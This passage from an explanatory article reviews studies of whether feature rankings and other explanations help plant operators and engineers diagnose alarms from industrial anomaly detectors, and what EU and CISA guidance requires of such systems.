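| 20 | 2.14 (30%) | 3.14 (10%) | 4.43 (5%) |

A list of ten features scored 4.29 when it omitted the culprit 5% of the time and 1.57 when it did so 40% of the time. The high omission rates roughly match a ranking by raw error for the LSTM detector on SWaT, and the medium rates roughly match the best combination of methods. The highest ratings were for the low rates, which no method in the benchmark achieved.

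At the medium rates, only the list of 20 features reached an average of 3, or "moderately useful". The survey used a version of SWaT with 34 features, so that list includes more than half of them. The result is also fragile, because the list of ten would have scored the same if two of the seven participants had each rated it one point higher. Its average was 2.86, compared with 3.14 for the list of 20.

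Fung and colleagues conclude that practitioners prefer to see 10 to 20 features. But the longer lists mostly came with lower omission rates, which could explain their higher ratings. When the omission rate was the same, the list of five scored higher than the list of 20 at 10% (4.14 against 3.14), 30% and 40%. The two lists tied at 20%, and the longer one was slightly ahead at 5%. These few practitioners seem to have wanted a short list that rarely omits the responsible feature, and to have accepted a longer one in exchange for fewer omissions.

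The rating for a list of all 34 features, only 2.43, is harder to explain. Such a list can't omit the feature responsible, and a reader could stop after the first 20 entries, which would be the same as those on the shorter list. The participants may have felt that a list of every feature wouldn't help them narrow down the cause, or they may have judged the lists by their length without thinking about how they would use them.

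Nobody in the survey diagnosed an anomaly. The researchers also told participants the omission rates, which an operator would have to discover through failed searches. One participant pointed out that the best length depends on how much follow-up testing it takes to identify the cause. Looking up ten sensor histories on a screen may take a few minutes, but inspecting ten valves in person could take most of a shift.

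### Alarms that staff can't diagnose or don't believe

Three survey participants also complained that false alarms currently led to "wild goose chases", and two said that alarms came with too little data and context to trace the cause.

The same researchers found similar problems in a larger study, *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2025), for which they interviewed 18 practitioners who work on protecting such systems. Practitioners often struggle with the tasks that follow detection, particularly diagnosing alarms, and the researchers propose designing AI tools for those tasks. Most research on detectors concentrates on raising the alarm, so this finding supports the general aim of attribution research, though not any particular method.

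*Detecting, Explaining, and Managing Anomalies in Industrial Control Systems (ICS)*, an earlier poster on the project by Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), divides the work into three stages. Staff set up the detection system before an incident, diagnose and respond to alarms during it, and use the stored alarms to improve the system afterwards. Their NDSS paper recommends attribution for the last stage, but the engineer's main job at that stage is often to reduce false alarms, and the localisation benchmarks excluded false alarms.

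The interviews also identified barriers to adopting AI, including limited data collection and low trust in vendors' technology. The poster also lists regulatory requirements and technical capability as barriers. Fung and colleagues recommend interactive pilot projects in which vendors demonstrate how a model works. This seems more promising than adding explanations to a finished product, since staff who distrust a vendor's detector have little reason to trust the same vendor's explanation of it. In a pilot, staff could run the detector on past alarms whose causes they already know.

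Frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore alerts, along with any explanations in them. In *How Industry Tackles Anomalies during Runtime* (2024), another interview study, three participants received emails about possible anomalies but had begun to ignore them because so many were false. The study also suggests that published systems are a poor guide to what companies use. Of the recent industry papers the researchers identified, 80% applied self-developed algorithms, but only two of the companies in the study had developed their own AI-based detection.

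Security practitioners outside industrial plants have the same priorities. Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues, in *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, interviewed 18 people who use, manage or design tools that classify things such as files and network traffic. Most participants were more concerned about whether machine learning gave correct answers than about being unable to see how it worked, which researchers commonly assume is the main obstacle to its use in security. They described false alarms as an overwhelming problem.

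They did not always find simple rules easier to understand, either. A rule can be hard to interpret if it is complex or if somebody else wrote it. A plant that replaces its detector with hand-written rules to avoid needing explanations may still need them once the engineer who wrote the rules has left.

Mink and colleagues showed participants four kinds of explanation: highlighted features, a confidence score, similar examples, and the history of the suspicious item. The participants thought highlighted features could help them check whether the model was working correctly. To understand the event and decide what to do next, they wanted more context, such as links to earlier events and a way to ask follow-up questions. Some feared that explanations would overload or mislead analysts.

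That distinction matters for plants because engineers repair the detector, while operators respond to its alarms. These practitioners found a feature ranking more useful for repairing a detector than for responding to alarms. However, they judged example explanations and did not use them on real alarms, and Mink and colleagues say they do not attempt to generalise from such a small sample.

### Trying explanations at a copper mine and a pulp mill

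Operators in two process industries have used explanations of a model built for their own plants. In *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024) worked with eight control room operators in copper mining and six in paper pulp production. The models were forecasters, not anomaly detectors. One predicted the copper concentration during flotation, which separates copper minerals from crushed ore. The other predicted the Kappa number, a measure of how much lignin remains in wood pulp.

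The dashboard showed the forecast, the precision of past forecasts, and a matrix of feature importance taken from the model's own variable weights. Operators could also open a graph for each sensor that marked the moments the model weighted most. For safety reasons, the researchers tested the dashboard in a room away from the controls.

The matrix's one clear benefit was that it led operators to look at the high-ranked sensors first. But most did not understand it at first glance. Those who knew less about AI often assumed that an important feature caused the predicted change. They were therefore puzzled that Kappa itself was important for predicting Kappa, although a recent value is often a good predictor of the next one. Others understood the matrix but disagreed with the model's priorities.

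Some misunderstandings were unrelated to the ranking. Most participants thought that the model itself adjusted the important features to improve the results, and a few believed that it could act on the process. That belief would be reasonable in a plant full of automatic controls, but it is dangerous because an operator might wait for the model to correct a problem. Some also mistook the range of past forecasts for the range in which the process should stay.

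*Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models* (Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper, reports a test of whether the operators understood the model. The researchers covered a forecast with a sheet of paper and asked the operator to predict it using the explanations. Only two of seven pulp operators and two of six mine operators relied on the explanations. These totals do not match the six and eight who took part. The others used their usual sensors to predict where the process was going.

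This doesn't necessarily mean that the explanations were bad. If the model is accurate, an operator who knows the process can predict the forecast without understanding the model. The test becomes informative when the model is wrong, because its forecast then differs from what the process will do. Brorsson and colleagues recommend balancing correct and incorrect forecasts in future tests. An engineer looking for a detector's errors also needs to recognise when the model's predictions will differ from the plant's behaviour.

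### What the operators wanted in its place

Zhang and colleagues conclude that feature importance alone is not enough. The operators normally investigate a problem by plotting several variables on one graph and looking for relationships between them, but with the dashboard they had to find each sensor, remember its value at a given time, and scroll to the next. The operators wanted to compare sensors directly. The researchers recommend an overview that lets each operator open further details and arrange the data to suit how they work.

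All eight mine operators had trouble finding the information they needed for the forecasting test. Follow-up questions revealed that the dashboard left out sensors they normally rely on. Attributions only score the inputs a model has, so an operator's complaint about a missing sensor may be useful evidence that the model lacks a necessary input.

Operators also wanted to give feedback and learn how it affected the model. Some said they would trust the model less if its forecasts turned out wrong, a reaction designers should want.

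Zhang and colleagues also make a riskier suggestion about trust. They argue that operators can judge a prediction better when the explanation features the variables they consider essential, even if the model uses different ones. Such an explanation might be more familiar, but it would no longer be faithful to the model, and it could hide a fault. The mine's model used an encoded day of the month, which the operators did not understand because it is not part of the process they control. The researchers suggest that such variables may be inappropriate for people with little experience of machine learning. But an engineer would want to know why a flotation model depends on the day of the month. The dependence might reflect a regular delivery or maintenance schedule, or it might be a shortcut, like the network detectors' use of the time-to-live field.

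Zhang, Methnani and colleagues turned to counterfactuals in their later work on the pulp process, *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces*. Counterfactuals may suit operators who think in terms of causes, but they describe how the model would respond to a changed input, not how the plant would.

### A power plant where operators liked the ranking

The trial most relevant to plant anomaly detectors involved staff of a coal power plant in Boxberg, Germany. In *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, Dix, Koltermann and colleagues built a dashboard for an autoencoder and demonstrated it to operators at a training centre in September 2023. They then interviewed five of the operators, whose experience ranged from a few months to 40 years, for about 15 minutes each.

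The dashboard shows how strongly each signal contributed to an anomaly, measured by its share of the reconstruction error. The operators rated this the most helpful explanation because it would help them decide where to send a field operator. They also liked a graph that compared a signal's actual course with its expected one. They currently have to look up a signal's limits in one part of the control system and its readings in another.

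Two other features supplied context. One listed the alarms that had gone off during the anomaly, so operators would not have to search for them manually. The other found past anomalies with a similar pattern of errors across the signals. Operators thought this would be most useful when the cause of the earlier anomaly was already known. For example, if a clogged mill had produced the same pattern two weeks before, the crew could check for a clog.

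The tasks differed from those at the mine and the pulp mill, which may explain why the results seem to contradict each other. A ranking can show operators where to look first without explaining why a forecast is rising. The power plant dashboard also put the ranking next to other evidence. Perhaps most importantly, the power plant operators gave opinions after a demonstration, while those in the other trial had to use the explanations in a task, which is more likely to expose misunderstandings.

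The expected curve can also mislead, because it is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the present readings, which may be false. If one of a tank's two gauges is stuck at a low level, the autoencoder may reconstruct a low level for both, so the graph would show the working gauge departing from its expected curve. An operator who had learned to trust the comparison might then send someone to the wrong gauge.

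Dix and colleagues wanted operators to be able to judge whether an alarm was true or false, but they did not test whether operators could. The dashboard ran on exported data, and the interviews contained no diagnoses that the researchers could score. The respondents pointed out that some evidence never reaches the control room. For example, a field operator standing next to an engine may hear a strange noise that no sensor records.

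The operators were most worried about a button for confirming or rejecting anomalies. A "chronic dissenter" who always clicked "reject" could train the system to stop reporting real anomalies. Different people might also give conflicting explanations of the same event. Even careful operators could disagree about a plant that is recovering, so the button needs separate options for whether the plant was disturbed and whether anybody needed to act.

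This trial and the one in mining and pulp both belonged to EXPLAIN, a European research project, and staff of the automation company ABB took part in both, so the trials are not fully independent. The project's guidebook, *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, warns that operators often don't distinguish the model from its explanation. They could therefore lose trust in a detector that raises a correct alarm with a poor ranking, or trust a poor detector because its ranking is persuasive. The guidebook recommends evaluating the model and the explanation separately.

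### Did WaXAI raise operators' confidence?

Some claims about operators come from studies that seem not to have involved any. In 2024, Mathuros, Venugopalan and Adepu presented WaXAI, which combines two anomaly detectors with several explanation methods. In a University of Bristol press release, Adepu says the system gives human operators clear insights and "enhanced confidence" in handling security incidents.

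The evidence described for WaXAI comes from recorded SWaT data. The paper's abstract says that Mathuros and colleagues used explanations to increase transparency and trust, and measured which explanation methods worked better in their experiments. Neither the abstract nor the press release mentions participants, and the press release says that a score for the perceived correctness and confidence of the explanations was still in development. *Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks*, a news report on the work in Communications of the ACM, describes the detectors and explanation methods in more detail but mentions no trial with operators. The claim about confidence therefore appears to be a prediction.

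Even a measured rise in confidence would not show whether WaXAI helped, because people can become more confident in wrong answers. The reported detection results also don't show whether operators would be better off using both detectors, as the researchers recommended. Together, the two detectors caught all but one of the 41 attacks, but if an alarm from either one counts, the operator also receives the false alarms of both. An operator who already gets too many false alarms might prefer to miss another attack or two, depending on how serious the attacks were.

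### Looking for results from working systems

The published trials above do not measure whether staff find more real faults, or find them faster, once they have explanations, though this is the outcome that matters most to a plant. No published study appears to have measured it for an anomaly detector in a working water, chemical or power plant.

ITEA, the research programme that included EXPLAIN, reports that one partner has commercially launched a vibration monitoring system and that another tool, for visual product inspection, is in internal use. The launch shows that the company thinks it can sell the system, but to show that the explanations help, it would have to compare diagnoses made with and without them.

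The closest measured result comes from computer security. In *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues studied a pilot deployment at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. They added software to the analysts' tools to record their use without interrupting the work. The analysts made little use of the AI's explanations, and their decisions did not become more accurate.

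This is stronger evidence about everyday use than any interview, because it records what people did, but it is weaker evidence about what explanations can do for someone who reads them. Suppose an explanation raises an analyst's accuracy from 80% to 90%, but she opens it for only one alarm in ten. Her overall accuracy rises by just one percentage point, which a small pilot could easily miss. Nyre-Yu and colleagues conclude that designers need to consider users' workflows, surroundings and inclination to trust the explanations.

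A plant could run a more informative trial by showing explanations for a random half of its alarms. Staff would record their first diagnosis, maintenance crews would record what they eventually found, and the tool would log whether anyone opened the explanation. Serious alarms are rare, so several plants might have to pool their records. Someone would also have to check a sample of dismissed alarms, because otherwise explanations that led operators to dismiss real faults would appear to have saved time.

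### What official guidance and law ask for

Official documents ask for output that people can understand and check, but they don't prescribe feature attribution. In December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies published guidance for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. It advises operators to request clear documentation of how an AI system reaches its decisions. It also says that owners should explore interpretable models or explanation tools "where possible", but calls it an open question whether these would be adequate for industrial control.

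Other parts of the guidance are more specific. Owners should know the conditions in which a system can fail and its ratio of false alarms to correct ones. Staff should learn to check its output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. In the two-gauge example, a technician could find the faulty gauge by looking into the tank.

The EU's AI Act is binding law, and its high-risk category includes AI systems intended as safety components in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's introductory text excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. Because the intended purpose matters more than the algorithm, a detector that only looks for intruders may fall outside these rules, while a similar model that protects a pump from overheating may fall within them.

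The EXPLAIN Project guidebook cites the two articles most relevant to explanations. Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires effective human oversight. The people responsible for oversight must be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools available. They must also be able to stay aware of the danger of relying too much on the system, and to disregard its output.

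Neither article requires SHAP, LIME or a ranking of sensors. A supplier could use attributions to help show compliance, but if operators mistake a chart of them for a list of causes, it would be poor evidence that they can interpret the output correctly. Documented accuracy, a plain warning about known weaknesses and a comparison of actual and expected readings might meet the requirement better.

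The Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for its rules on these high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these rules to December 2027 at the latest. A plant buying a detector should therefore confirm the current date before relying on the rules in a contract. It can also write its own requirements into the contract now, including a test in which its operators have to tell real alarms from false ones.
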